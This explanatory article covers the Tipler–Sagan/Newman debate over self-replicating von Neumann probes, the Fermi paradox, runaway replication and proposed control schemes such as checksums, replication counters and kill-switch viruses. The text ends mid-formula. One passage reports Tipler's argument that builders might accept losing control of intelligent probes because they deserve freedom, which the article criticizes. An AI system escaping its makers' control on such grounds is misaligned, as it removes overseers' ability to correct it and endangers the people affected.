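# Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler: would anyone build self-replicating probes?

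## What did Tipler argue, and why did it need self-replicating probes?

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, builds copies of itself from material there, and sends the copies on to more stars. In 1980 Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, argued that any advanced civilization would launch such probes and that they would have filled the Galaxy long ago. He concluded from their absence from the Solar System that we are alone. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that such probes could consume the Galaxy, so prudent civilizations would not build them.

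The dispute is part of the study of the Fermi paradox, which is that we expect extraterrestrial civilizations to exist but see no sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, but the argument came later. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) credits Michael Hart with publishing it first and sums it up as "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". Hart's 1975 paper began with the observation that no extraterrestrials are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Hart calculated that starships flying at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if each colony paused before building its own ships. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so somebody should have arrived by now.

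Hart's ships carried colonists, which was a weakness. Colonists are fragile and expensive to keep alive between the stars, and they may find a pleasant planet and stay there. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, saw Tipler's machines as a way to avoid the expense and fragility. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, adds that some worlds suit living settlers better than others, which could leave whole regions of the Galaxy empty, but that this should affect machines looking for raw material much less.

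### The argument and the machine

Tipler published "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, and a Catalan magazine printed a translation the next year as Tipler (1981), *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A species that can communicate by radio between the stars also has, or within a few centuries will have, rockets at least as good as ours.
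2. Such a species will build a machine of roughly human intelligence that can copy itself. (Computer experts of the time expected one on Earth within a century.)
3. The machine and the rocket together make a self-replicating probe, and a few of these can explore the whole Galaxy in less than 300 million years at an affordable price.
4. If such species exist, at least one of them will launch.
5. Billions of stars are old enough for a launch to have happened more than 300 million years ago.
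6. No such probes are in the Solar System.

Therefore no such species has arisen anywhere else in the Galaxy.

The first two steps rely on the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our own development is typical. Tipler chose it shrewdly, because the astronomers who listened for alien radio signals needed it too. Without it, they had no reason to think that aliens had discovered radio. He pointed out that humans were building rockets some 600 years before they suspected that radio waves existed.

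The idea of a self-copying machine comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-reproducing automata in the late 1940s. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* quotes Tipler's description of von Neumann's universal constructor as a machine "capable of making any device, given the construction materials and a construction ...". Such a machine could also make a copy of itself, and von Neumann showed that it is possible in theory. Tipler also cited human beings as evidence, because he regarded them as universal constructors specialized for the surface of the Earth.

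His probe carries this machine as its payload, along with an engine for braking on arrival and a solar sail or electric drive for travel within the target system. There the machine looks for asteroids, comets and other debris left over from the formation of the planets. Some asteroids are mostly iron and nickel, others hold large amounts of hydrocarbons, and Tipler expected similar material around practically every star. The machine uses this material to build copies of itself and of the rocket, and sends them to the nearest stars. Then it explores the system and radios its findings home. It needs something like human intelligence because it has to prospect, repair itself and improvise too far away for anyone to help. Tipler thought that the limits of computers, not rockets, kept humanity from starting at once.

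Tipler did not invent the idea of self-replicating probes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a history and survey of the field, lists informal speculations from 1978 and 1979 and credits Robert Freitas with the first quantitative engineering study of a complete probe, in 1979 and 1980. Tipler added the inference from the probes' absence.

### Two timescales and a price

The front of an expanding wave of probes moves one star at a time. If neighboring stars lie a distance d apart, the probe flies at speed v and each copy takes a time t to build, then the front advances at

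speed = d / (d/v + t)

Tipler assumed that stars are 5 light years apart, and that a fast probe travels at 5% of the speed of light and takes 100 years to copy itself. Each flight also takes 100 years, so the probes advance 5 light years every 200 years, or 0.025 light years a year. At that rate they would cross the Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across, in 4 million years.

For the slow probe, Tipler assumed only the rockets of his own day. A chemical rocket that used Jupiter to swing in close to the Sun, and fired its engine there, could leave the Solar System at about 90 kilometers a second, or 0.0003c. Each hop between stars would take nearly 17,000 years. At this speed the building time hardly matters, since even a thousand years would add only about 6% to each hop. Crossing the Galaxy would take roughly 300 million years, less than 3% of its age.

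Tipler kept the price down by proposing to send the design of a fast probe aboard a slow one. Almost all the cost of a fast probe is fuel, and he reckoned that a nuclear-powered one able to brake at its destination would cost about a hundred times the gross national product of the United States. The slow probe would instead build the fast ones at the first star it reached, using local material and fuel. He estimated that a slow probe would cost under $1 billion and that sending three would make the risk of total failure very small. Exploring the Galaxy would then cost $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program, though the senders would have to wait some 10,000 years for the first news.

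Tipler needed self-replicating probes mainly because ordinary ones would cost too much. At a billion dollars per star, sending them to a hundred billion stars would cost 10<sup>20</sup> dollars, so his opponents could easily have answered that no one would pay for enough of them. If the probes copy themselves, the senders buy only three, however many stars the Galaxy holds, because each new generation is built from rubble the senders had no use for. The probes then reach the rest of the Galaxy "with no further expense to the original species", in the English text that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reproduces.

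### One launch is enough

If exploring the Galaxy took a sustained effort by many civilizations, the absence of probes could be explained by most civilizations losing interest. But with self-replicating probes, one civilization has to launch only one. "Once the probe is launched, coverage of the entire galaxy is automatic," Tipler wrote in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), and it continues at the same pace even if the senders die out. Anyone who explains the missing probes by what aliens choose to do must therefore claim that every civilization chose not to launch one, including every faction within it that could afford to.

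Tipler tried to answer in advance the objection that all civilizations might destroy themselves, or get bored, within a century of inventing interstellar radio and so never build self-replicating probes. The Drake equation estimates the number of communicating civilizations by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. Tipler took an optimistic rate from Sagan, one new civilization every ten years. With a lifetime of 100 years, only ten would exist in the Galaxy at any moment, much too far apart to hold a conversation.

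Tipler also used the absence of probes to estimate how rare communicating species are. Of about a hundred billion stars that could have produced a species whose probes reached us, none had. He therefore put the probability that a habitable planet produces a communicating species within five billion years at no more than about one in ten billion.

For radio astronomers this was awkward. Nearly every motive for sending signals is also a motive for sending a probe, and a probe does not have to guess which frequency the other side is listening on. Tipler suggested that it could put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles wide into orbit around the inhabited planet. Silence on the radio proves little, because we may have tuned to the wrong channel, but the missing sign would mean that there was nobody to listen for. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he had NASA's search program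 struck from the next year's budget. Tipler himself was still calling the search "a waste of time and money" twelve years later, in Tipler (1993), *SETI--a waste of time!*

### The letters in *Physics Today*

Tipler published a short version of the argument, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, as a guest comment in *Physics Today* in April 1981. The magazine printed the replies in March 1982. The first, by Preuss and Bolin in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, welcomed a challenge to Sagan's confidence that the Galaxy is full of civilizations. Most of the others were hostile.

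Frank Drake, who devised the equation, objected that Tipler had treated the possible as inevitable. He thought nobody would pay for a result 100,000 years away. A probe that reported back within about a century would have to fly at a tenth of the speed of light, which Drake estimated would take as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, replied that Drake had overestimated the cost of the fast probe by a factor of a hundred or more, and that the slow one would be enough. But his own figures for the slow probe had changed. It now cost between $3 billion and $30 billion and flew at 0.0001c, a third of the earlier speed. With the same spacing between stars, crossing the Galaxy would take about a billion years. This doesn't undermine his argument, because the Galaxy is more than ten times that age.

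Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, made a stronger objection. He argued that humans are barely willing to spend $30 billion on something that pays off in 20 years, and he could easily believe that the chance of any species spending that much on a payoff 10,000 years away was below one in ten billion. That is Tipler's own number, and a chance that low would allow an intelligent species on every habitable planet. Tipler's calculation limits only the product of several probabilities, so its result fits both a Galaxy with no other intelligent species and one where they exist but won't spend the money on probes. Jonathan Katz, a physicist, doubted that a self-replicating machine was feasible and wrote that nothing humans had built was closer to reproducing than an abacus. His objection is less convincing now, because *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial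 intelligence* describes work toward 3D-printing entire robotic machines from extraterrestrial materials.

Several writers thought the probes would be foolish to build even if they were cheap. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos agreed with Tipler that humanity may well be the first technological species, but they found the machines silly and wondered who could guarantee that they would not turn on their makers. The Nadj family of California expected the probes to start eating one another. The physicist Gregory Benford asked whether "unleashing a flock of self-reproducing machines" was a smart move. He argued that copying errors would creep in, and that a society that plans a thousand years ahead would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light years) of home, if it launched them at all. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) took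 its headline from this side of the correspondence. The core of Sagan and Newman's reply was thus in print a year before they published it. Tipler had already considered the risk of losing control in 1980 and thought it manageable.

### Has anyone looked?

One correspondent, N. L. Cohen, asked how we know that Frank Tipler exists, given that hardly anyone has seen him. The joke had a point, because step 6 of Tipler's argument is a claim about the Solar System, and in 1980 there was little evidence for it.

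Tipler knew that the apparent absence of probes was not conclusive. One might have only just arrived, though he put the odds of a first arrival in the last twenty years at about one in a billion. A working probe would give off heat, so he suggested an infrared search of the asteroid belt. He relied most on Earth's long history. He argued that visitors would probably have come when the planet had only single-celled life and there was no one to hide from, and that by now the asteroid belt would be full of their debris.

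Freitas, who had designed a probe of this kind, replied in 1983 that nobody could yet tell whether the solar system contained one. By his count, telescopes could pick out a ten-meter object in only about 4 of the 260,000 cubic astronomical units inside Pluto's orbit (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Mining would not leave obvious signs either, because a probe that made ten copies of his design would use up one asteroid about 400 meters across. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), he called the whole argument a sophism.

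Coverage has improved unevenly since then. A NASA orbiter has photographed the Moon at a resolution of half a meter, and in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) considers the surfaces of the Earth and Moon well enough mapped to rule out artifacts lying in the open. We know very little about what lies farther out. Gregory Matloff, a physicist who studies interstellar propulsion, told Universe Today that the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, holds 100 million objects and that we have examined two of them.

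Ellery, a space engineer, also studied the chemistry of what a probe would leave behind, and the results count against Tipler's picture of a littered asteroid belt. A machine that has to make everything it needs from local rock must keep waste low. It would recycle its reagents and repair its tools or build them into new probes. Treating asteroid minerals with acid yields clays that are very hard to tell from natural ones, and many asteroids are already heaps of rubble, so digging marks would not stand out. Discarded porcelain insulators would reveal that a probe had been there, but Ellery does not expect much to turn up.

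He thinks the Moon is a better place to search, because its gravity makes it a more practical factory site than an asteroid. A factory there could run on nuclear reactors fueled with lunar thorium, which would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the soil. He also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon as payment for the materials it took, where only a species capable of serious mining would find it. The isotope test seems more useful, since it would work even if the probe left no gift.

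Ellery still believes that the paradox stands. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls Freitas's answer the most convincing one that leaves room for other civilizations in the Galaxy, but doubts that it works for large numbers of probes. We could have missed a few. Many civilizations, each sending self-replicating probes, might have put millions in the Solar System, and it is much harder to believe that we have overlooked them all.

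## What did Sagan and Newman reply?

Sagan and Newman published their reply, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", in the same journal as Tipler's article. Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell University and a leading advocate of listening for alien signals. Newman had worked with him there on how civilizations might spread between the stars. They gave several reasons why a Galaxy full of civilizations could look empty to us, the best known being the danger of self-replicating probes. They also objected to Tipler's reasoning and to his view of how fast civilizations would spread.

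### The charge of solipsism

According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman called Tipler's approach solipsistic because it made us the only technological civilization, contrary to the Copernican principle that we occupy no privileged place in the universe. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind certainly exists.

Tipler had relied on a version of the same principle, the principle of mediocrity, and concluded that there are no aliens. This makes the charge look especially awkward for him, but it is legitimate to assume something to see where it leads. If typical civilizations would have sent probes, and no probes are here, then one of the assumptions must be wrong. We can use the Copernican principle to decide what to expect before we look, but not to dismiss what we find.

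Some of Sagan's colleagues were less sure of the principle than he was. Iosif Shklovskii, the Soviet astronomer who wrote *Intelligent Life in the Universe* with him, thought that nobody could reliably estimate how often intelligence arises without understanding what makes it arise. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky suggested in 1972 that scientists had overreacted to the old belief that the universe exists for our benefit. The astronomer Milan Ćirković later described how to keep the principle by giving up a different assumption, that the Galaxy's past was much like its present. Gamma-ray bursts might have set back the development of life throughout the Galaxy. In that case, no civilization would have a head start of billions of years, and Tipler's probes would not have had time to arrive.

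Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* credits the 1983 paper with the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Newman and Sagan (1978) had already expressed the same idea in *Galactic Civilizations*. They wrote that our failure to find signs of alien engineering "is not evidence for the absence of extraterrestrial civilizations", since we may have looked in the wrong place or with the wrong instruments. The maxim is too strong as a general rule, because if a theory implies that we should see something and a proper search doesn't find it, that counts against the theory. The maxim helps against Tipler only to the extent that the search of the Solar System has been poor.

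### Slow diffusion

According to Kipping, Sagan and Newman also argued that expansion through the Galaxy would proceed by nonlinear diffusion. They had developed this idea in the 1978 report and published it in the journal *Icarus* in 1981 as an answer to Hart. Drake (1985) compared the process to the diffusion of a gas.

Sagan and Newman said Hart had confused the speed of a starship with the speed at which the frontier of settlement advances, which is slower because a new colony needs centuries or millennia before it can launch its own ships. They wrote that American space exploration could be called a fifth-order Phoenician venture, because the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled Spanish ports, the Spanish reached America and the United States went into space.

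The mathematics came partly from ecology. Biologists had successfully described the spread of muskrats through central Europe after 1905 by treating each animal as if it wandered at random, like a drunkard staggering from one lamppost to the next. Newman and Sagan added population growth and made emigration depend on crowding:

∂p/∂t = γp(1 − p/s) + ∇·[D(p/s)<sup>N</sup>∇p]

Here p is the population density, s is the most that the environment can support, and γ is the growth rate. The part with γ describes births, which slow down as a region fills up. The part with D describes people moving from crowded regions to emptier ones, and a larger N makes this depend more strongly on crowding. The solution settles into a wave with a constant speed:

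speed = k√(Dγ)

The factor k is 2 if crowding makes no difference (N = 0), about 0.7 for N = 1 and about 0.45 for N = 2. Only worlds at the frontier send out settlers, because the worlds behind it are full and surrounded by other full worlds. The number of settled worlds therefore grows with the cube of time rather than exponentially.

Newman and Sagan calculated that settlers from the nearest civilization could have reached Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years. If it kept its population constant, the figure rose to 13 billion years, close to the age of the universe. Newman and Sagan suggested that perhaps "only now are they about to arrive".

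They stressed that these times depend only weakly on the numbers put in, but the very long times come from assuming that populations barely grow and few people leave. If a fraction e of the population emigrates each year to stars a distance x away, then D = ex²/6. They estimated that humanity was growing by about 1% a year at the time, and that 0.03% of the population emigrated each year during the European colonization of North America in the eighteenth century. With these rates, settled stars one parsec (3.26 light years) apart and N = 1, the wave moves at 0.0016 light years a year and crosses the Galaxy in about 60 million years, which is slower than Tipler's fast probes but faster than his slow ones.

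Newman and Sagan had reasons for assuming this. At 2% growth a year, even settlers expanding at the speed of light would fill every habitable planet within 50 parsecs in 500 years, so any society that lasts must learn to limit its numbers. Carrying a community of colonists between the stars would also be enormously expensive. They considered, too, that a society that had abolished aging might become less willing to make dangerous voyages. Eric Jones, who later wrote to *Physics Today* about Tipler's machines, disagreed about how fast settlers would spread. In his simulations, the frontier moved at about a tenth of the ships' speed or faster.

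None of these limits would do much to slow a self-replicating probe, which has no crowded planet to leave and no passengers to keep alive. Ellery argues that the amount of material in a planetary system does not affect how fast probes reproduce, because it far exceeds what they need, and that models driven by population pressure do not describe exploration. The diffusion model is a serious answer to Hart but a weak one to Tipler, who had introduced his machines to avoid these difficulties.

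### Passed over on purpose

Kipping also reports that Sagan and Newman suggested aliens had deliberately left the Solar System alone because intelligence was evolving here. This is a form of the Zoo Hypothesis, which John Ball had proposed in 1973. In their 1978 report, Newman and Sagan imagined a "Codex Galactica", a law against colonizing or contacting inhabited planets, enforced by a civilization millions of years ahead of ours. They conceded that nobody could prove the idea, but thought that detecting other civilizations by radio would make it testable. The same report also considered a different possibility, that our radar and television signals might bring nearby civilizations here quickly.

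The timing is a problem for such a law, because our ancestors began to walk upright only a few million years ago, less than a thousandth of the Earth's history. Probes that came before then would have found no intelligent life to respect, so the law must also have protected planets inhabited by microbes. It must have covered the asteroids too, since a probe can take all the material it needs from them without touching the Earth. Kipping adds that the law requires one culture to prevail across the Galaxy, even though no message can travel faster than light.

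### The danger argument

Sagan and Newman's main objection was that self-replicating probes are too dangerous to build. Put together from later accounts, the argument runs:

1. A self-replicating probe turns the material it finds into more probes, which do the same, so their number grows exponentially.
2. If nothing stops the copying, the probes consume the matter of the Galaxy, including the home of whoever launched the first one.
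3. A civilization that can build such a machine can foresee this.
4. If it is prudent, it does not build one.
5. It also destroys any that it finds, because somebody else's probe is as dangerous as its own.

We should therefore expect to see no probes, however many civilizations there are.

Tipler's probes were cheap because they multiply without further help from the people who sent them, but Sagan and Newman argued that those people may be unable to stop them for the same reason. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they concluded that building the machines would be suicidal. The physicist Freeman Dyson had raised a similar fear in the 1960s, when he wrote of a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that astronomers ought to be able to observe.

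The last step is needed because a single reckless civilization anywhere in the history of the Galaxy would otherwise be enough to defeat the argument. Prudent civilizations can destroy a reckless one's probes if they find them in time. Kipping reports that Sagan and Newman suggested machines for this purpose, now often called hunter probes. Later researchers have simulated how these would affect the population of self-replicating probes.

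There is a gap between steps 3 and 4. If unlimited copying is dangerous, a prudent civilization might still build probes that stop copying themselves at a limit. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats Sagan and Newman's warning of a Galaxy-wide infection as an important objection, but predicts that advanced AI systems would respond in this way, by keeping replication slow, controlled and open to audit. To conclude that a civilization would build no probes at all, Sagan and Newman also need a reason to distrust such limits.

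### How long would it take?

Suppose each machine weighs one tonne and copies itself once every 100 years, and every copy does the same. A hundred billion stars like the Sun contain about 2×10<sup>44</sup> grams of matter, enough for 2×10<sup>38</sup> machines. Since 2<sup>127</sup> is about 1.7×10<sup>38</sup>, a population that started with one machine would use up all this matter after about 127 doublings.

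| Matter used | Machines | Doublings | Time at 100 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for one machine per star | 10<sup>11</sup> | 37 | 3,700 years |
| The Earth | 6×10<sup>21</sup> | 72 | 7,200 years |
| The Sun | 2×10<sup>27</sup> | 91 | 9,100 years |
| All the stars in the Galaxy | 2×10<sup>38</sup> | 127 | 12,700 years |

Tipler's plan needs only the doublings in the top row. A hundred billion one-tonne machines would weigh about as much as one asteroid four kilometers across. The other 90 doublings would cause the catastrophe. The size of the machine makes little difference, since machines weighing ten million tonnes each would still need only 104 doublings to consume the stars.

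Ellery attributes somewhat different figures to the 1983 paper: 150 generations, over roughly a million years, producing 10<sup>47</sup> probes that then cannibalize each other. These figures are hard to reconcile with machines like Tipler's. Dividing the mass of the Galaxy's stars among 10<sup>47</sup> probes leaves 0.002 grams for each, about the weight of a mosquito. Reaching that number also takes 156 doublings. If the number only doubles each generation, 150 generations give about 10<sup>45</sup> probes, which would still weigh only a seventh of a gram each.

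The last column of the table has a more serious problem. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no machine can consume all of it in 12,700 years. The machines can keep doubling at full speed only while they have unused matter within reach. Once those in the middle run out, only those at the edge can go on multiplying, and the total grows with the cube of time, as Newman and Sagan had found for settlers. How long the Galaxy lasts then depends on the speed of the frontier. At the speed of Tipler's fast probes, it would last about four million years.

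The frontier would have to advance at 10% of the speed of light, including stops, to cross the Galaxy in the million years Ellery gives. That is four times as fast as Tipler's. But 150 generations in a million years is one every 6,700 years, while Tipler's fast probes have a 200-year cycle, so Sagan and Newman's probes would replicate more slowly than those, although Centauri Dreams says the pair assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. The important difference may be that Tipler's probes make a few copies at each star and move on, while Sagan and Newman's keep copying.

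The argument also assumes that a machine can use any kind of matter. Heavy elements make up only about 2% of the Sun. Limiting the machines to these would end their growth less than six doublings sooner, but nearly all of that material is inside stars, where a probe designed to mine asteroids can't reach it. To consume the Galaxy, the machines would have to be able to dismantle stars. Ellery told Universe Today that uncontrolled replicators could spread only as far as resources were available.

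None of this is very reassuring for the people deciding whether to launch, because their own planet could disappear within 7,200 years of the first probe starting work on it. The speed of light makes almost no difference on the scale of a single planet.

### By design or by error

Replication could run away in two ways, which later summaries often confuse. In runaway by design, the machine works perfectly, and its builders set no limit on its copying. In runaway by error, the builders included a limit, but a copying error removed it from one probe's instructions. That probe's descendants inherit the error and soon outnumber the others, because they keep copying after the others stop.

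Ellery's account comes closest to describing a runaway by design, since the copying never stops and the disaster requires no error. *Science Fiction and the Probe* also focuses on how fast the probes multiply. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) instead summarizes Sagan and Newman's paper as a warning about mutations. Wiley does the same in more detail, saying that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out the home world, or to break any reasonable limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of themselves.

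Sagan and Newman probably relied on both the growth numbers and copying errors, for different parts of the argument. The numbers describe how quickly unlimited copying would consume the Galaxy, whatever removed the limit. Copying errors are the reason not to trust a limit in the first place. Letters to *Physics Today* had already raised both ideas by 1983.

Runaway replication by design is the weaker argument against Tipler, because he never proposed a machine that would copy itself without end. Only a malicious or extraordinarily careless civilization would build one. Wiley sets malice aside, since neither side had it in mind, and thinks they disagreed because they imagined different builders. Sagan and Newman pictured a civilization slightly ahead of ours that recklessly added self-replication to a probe much like our own. Tipler pictured a far more advanced one, whose probes would be intelligent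 enough to notice when one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal.

Runaway replication caused by a copying error is harder to dismiss, since it could happen even to careful builders. The risk depends on how often an error would disable the limit on copying without disabling the probe, which the growth calculation leaves out. Putting a probe at every star would take about a hundred billion copies, and a single error of that kind might be enough to cause a runaway.

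## Could self-replicating probes be kept under control?

Tipler had addressed this danger before Sagan and Newman raised it. In his 1980 article, he accepted that a copying error might omit the program that keeps a probe under control, leaving the new probe uncontrolled. He offered three ways to deal with this.

The builders could build the control program into the rest of the software so tightly that a copy without it would not work. Genetic engineers, he noted, impose similar restrictions on the cells they alter. In its simplest form, this method catches only errors that destroy the control program. A small change that raised the limit from three copies to three thousand might leave the software running. The builders could catch that too, for example by encrypting the construction plans with a key calculated from the control program. Changing a single digit of the program would then change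 the key and make the plans unreadable.

Tipler also suggested that the probes could found colonies of the builders' own species, and that these colonies would destroy any runaway probe. A probe would synthesize a fertilized egg, grow it in an artificial womb and have robots raise the child. But each probe builds the colony in its own system, so a faulty probe might never build the colony meant to control it. The nearest working colony would be light years away and would have to notice the runaway in time.

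Finally, the builders might not mind losing control of their probes. Tipler argued that a probe with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal instead of flesh and bone, and that a civilization that had outgrown racism would recognize its right to freedom. This argument gives a reason to accept the loss of control but no way to prevent it, and it doesn't address the harm to people whose planet a probe was dismantling.

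### How rare would a dangerous error have to be?

A von Neumann machine copies its stored instructions without interpreting them, so a probe that reproduced this way would pass any errors in them to its descendants. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), von Neumann required a self-reproducing machine to be able to pass on mutations. But the machine he designed contained nothing that would cause them. To keep probes from evolving, engineers would have to remove the sources of error or catch errors before they spread.

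Wiley thought ordinary computers show how well this can work. A computer's main memory holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine must restore every bit thousands of times a second. Computers all over the world do this constantly and leave a negligible number of errors uncorrected. He suggested that a simple checksum might be enough to stop a mutated probe from working. A checksum is a number calculated from the whole program, and if a copy gives a different number, the parent rejects it.

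The arithmetic supports him. Covering the Galaxy would take 10<sup>11</sup> copies, so keeping the chance of even one runaway below 1% requires that a dangerous error go undetected less than once in 10<sup>13</sup> copies. A checksum of b bits misses about one random error in 2<sup>b</sup>, so 44 bits would meet this target even if every copy were damaged.

Builders can also repair errors in a copy instead of rejecting it. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, proposes storing several copies of the program and protecting them with error-correcting codes. One of his examples, the Golay code, adds 11 bits to every 12 bits of data. Eleven bits can represent 2,048 cases, which is exactly the number of ways to have zero, one, two or three errors among the 23 bits (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771). The code can therefore correct up to three errors. It can't reliably correct four, but engineers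 can layer such codes to make failure as unlikely as they want, though this takes more memory.

Random damage to stored data is therefore manageable. The harder cases are a fault in the checking machinery, damage to a probe after it has passed inspection, and a mistake in the original program.

Wiley also compared probes with the cells of the human body. A body goes through about 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime, a hundred thousand times the number of copies needed to cover the Galaxy, and many people never get cancer. He reasoned that if probes were only as reliable as cells, the chance of a runaway anywhere in the Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. Cancer causes around 30% of deaths in developed countries (Ellery 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*), which would make the chance of a runaway about three in a million. Wiley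 expected engineers to do far better because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead.

On these figures, cells start a fatal cancer only about once in 3×10<sup>16</sup> divisions, which is several thousand times better than the target for probes. But a probe alone at its star has only its own checks, while the body also restrains abnormal cells. The immune system attacks them, and a tumor needs a blood supply before it can grow large.

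Cancer also usually takes several mutations in the same line of cells, and most human cells can divide only about 50 times. Probes that crossed the Galaxy in hops of 5 light years would go through 20,000 generations. Any small errors that got past the checks would have many more generations to accumulate.

Cancer and runaway probes also differ in their consequences. A tumor dies with its host, and a species can survive even if cancer kills a third of its members. Runaway probes don't depend on a host, and in Sagan and Newman's scenario a single lineage would be enough to consume the galaxy.

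Wiley's calculation also covers only one civilization. In the same paper, he estimated that if civilizations are as common as optimists believe, between 100 and 10<sup>11</sup> probes should have reached each star. He meant to show how much their absence needs explaining. Making that many probes would take between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> copies. The lower number is a thousandth of the cell divisions in one human life, while the higher number equals the cell divisions in a million lives and would produce about 300,000 runaways if probes were only as reliable as cells. The comparison with cancer is therefore reassuring only if few civilizations launch probes, although an 80-bit checksum would deal with random errors even at the higher number.

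### Counting the generations

Many people know the fear of runaway machines as "gray goo", a term the engineer K. Eric Drexler coined. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined replicators built from individual molecules that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Universe Today reports that he thought such a disaster unlikely and later wished he had never used the term, though he still believed that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accidents with these machines. Gray goo and a runaway probe both grow exponentially, but the probe is much larger and might take years or centuries to copy itself. Ellery cites an estimate by Freitas that runaway replication on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4°C within two years, so people would notice it, but nobody would be around to notice a runaway probe at another star.

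Ellery thinks that people greatly exaggerate the danger but that engineers must still address it. On the Moon, they could control the machines by withholding a supply the machines need. That would not work on a probe light years away, so he proposes building a limit into its memory.

He took the idea from biology. Our chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which get shorter each time a cell divides. When they become too short, the cell stops dividing. This is called the Hayflick limit, and it is about 50 divisions for human cells.

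Ellery's probe would store its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that resists radiation and that the Apollo spacecraft used. Each bit is a tiny magnetized ring. A tail of blank rings sits in front of the instructions, one for each generation that the builders want to allow. Copying then goes like this:

1. The parent removes one ring from its own tail.
2. A second counter keeps track of how many offspring the parent makes in this generation, normally two.
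3. The parent builds a blank memory for each offspring, with the same shortened tail.
4. It copies the instructions into the new memory.

The probes lose only blank rings until the tail runs out, after which further copying would cut into the instructions. If each machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working, the population triples every generation. Thirteen rings allow about 1.6 million machines, and by Ellery's count 24 rings allow 424 billion, enough for every star in the Galaxy.

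The probes would not necessarily reach every star, though. Twenty-four hops of 5 light years cover only 120 light years. Roughly 29,000 stars lie within that distance, so the full population would come to some 15 million machines per star. To cover the Galaxy in 24 generations, the probes would have to fly past most nearby stars and make hops of thousands of light years. At a tenth of the speed of light, each hop would take tens of thousands of years. A probe may be able to last that long, since Tipler's slow probe had to survive for 17,000 years.

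The builders could instead keep the short hops and lengthen the tail to 20,000 rings. But the mass of a population that triples each generation would equal that of all the stars in the Galaxy after only about 80 generations, so a tail that long would not prevent a runaway. The probes would need a different kind of limit, such as a fixed number of copies at each star.

An error could also lengthen the tail. Ellery wants the parent to remove a physical ring rather than lower a number in its software, because a stray change to one bit cannot put a ring back. But the parent also builds the offspring's tail and could make a mistake. One extra ring would do limited harm, allowing that branch one more generation and at most tripling its final size. An error in the instructions for building tails would be much worse. If it made each parent give its offspring a full-length tail, the count would restart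 with every generation.

Most cancers do something similar. In 85–90% of human tumors, cells produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the telomeres, and most of the rest lengthen them by another method. Ellery recognizes the parallel and regards the second counter as the weak point, because if it failed, a probe could keep making offspring without using up its tail. A design with one offspring per generation would not need that counter but would take longer to reach the same population.

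As a last defense, he would store a computer virus in the probe's memory, set to activate when the probe starts on a third offspring. He first considered having the virus cut all the connections in the neural networks that control the probe, but metal can grow fine whiskers that might reconnect them. His virus instead resets the networks so that they can only output their own settings. This helps only if the virus and its trigger have survived the copying too. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, his editorial for the same journal issue, Ellery wrote that a safe design would need several layers of protection that engineers had yet to explore.

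A prudent civilization has simpler choices. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions probes that do not replicate and probes that manufacture things locally under strict constraints. These are easier to control, but a probe that cannot copy itself loses the advantage that made Tipler's plan cheap.

### Would the probes wear out first?

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that copying errors would make the probes die out long before they filled the Galaxy. He meant errors in the machinery, which can build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. For example, a slightly inaccurate cutting tool makes a less accurate one, and the error grows with each copy.

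Kowald, who works on the biology of aging, took the idea from an old worry about cells. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes build faultier ones. Biologists showed in the 1970s that the error rate settles at a steady level if ribosomes are accurate enough, but that below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. They called this an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above the threshold.

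For probes, Kowald used a simple model:

S(n) = q<sup>n</sup>

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S<sub>d</sub>)

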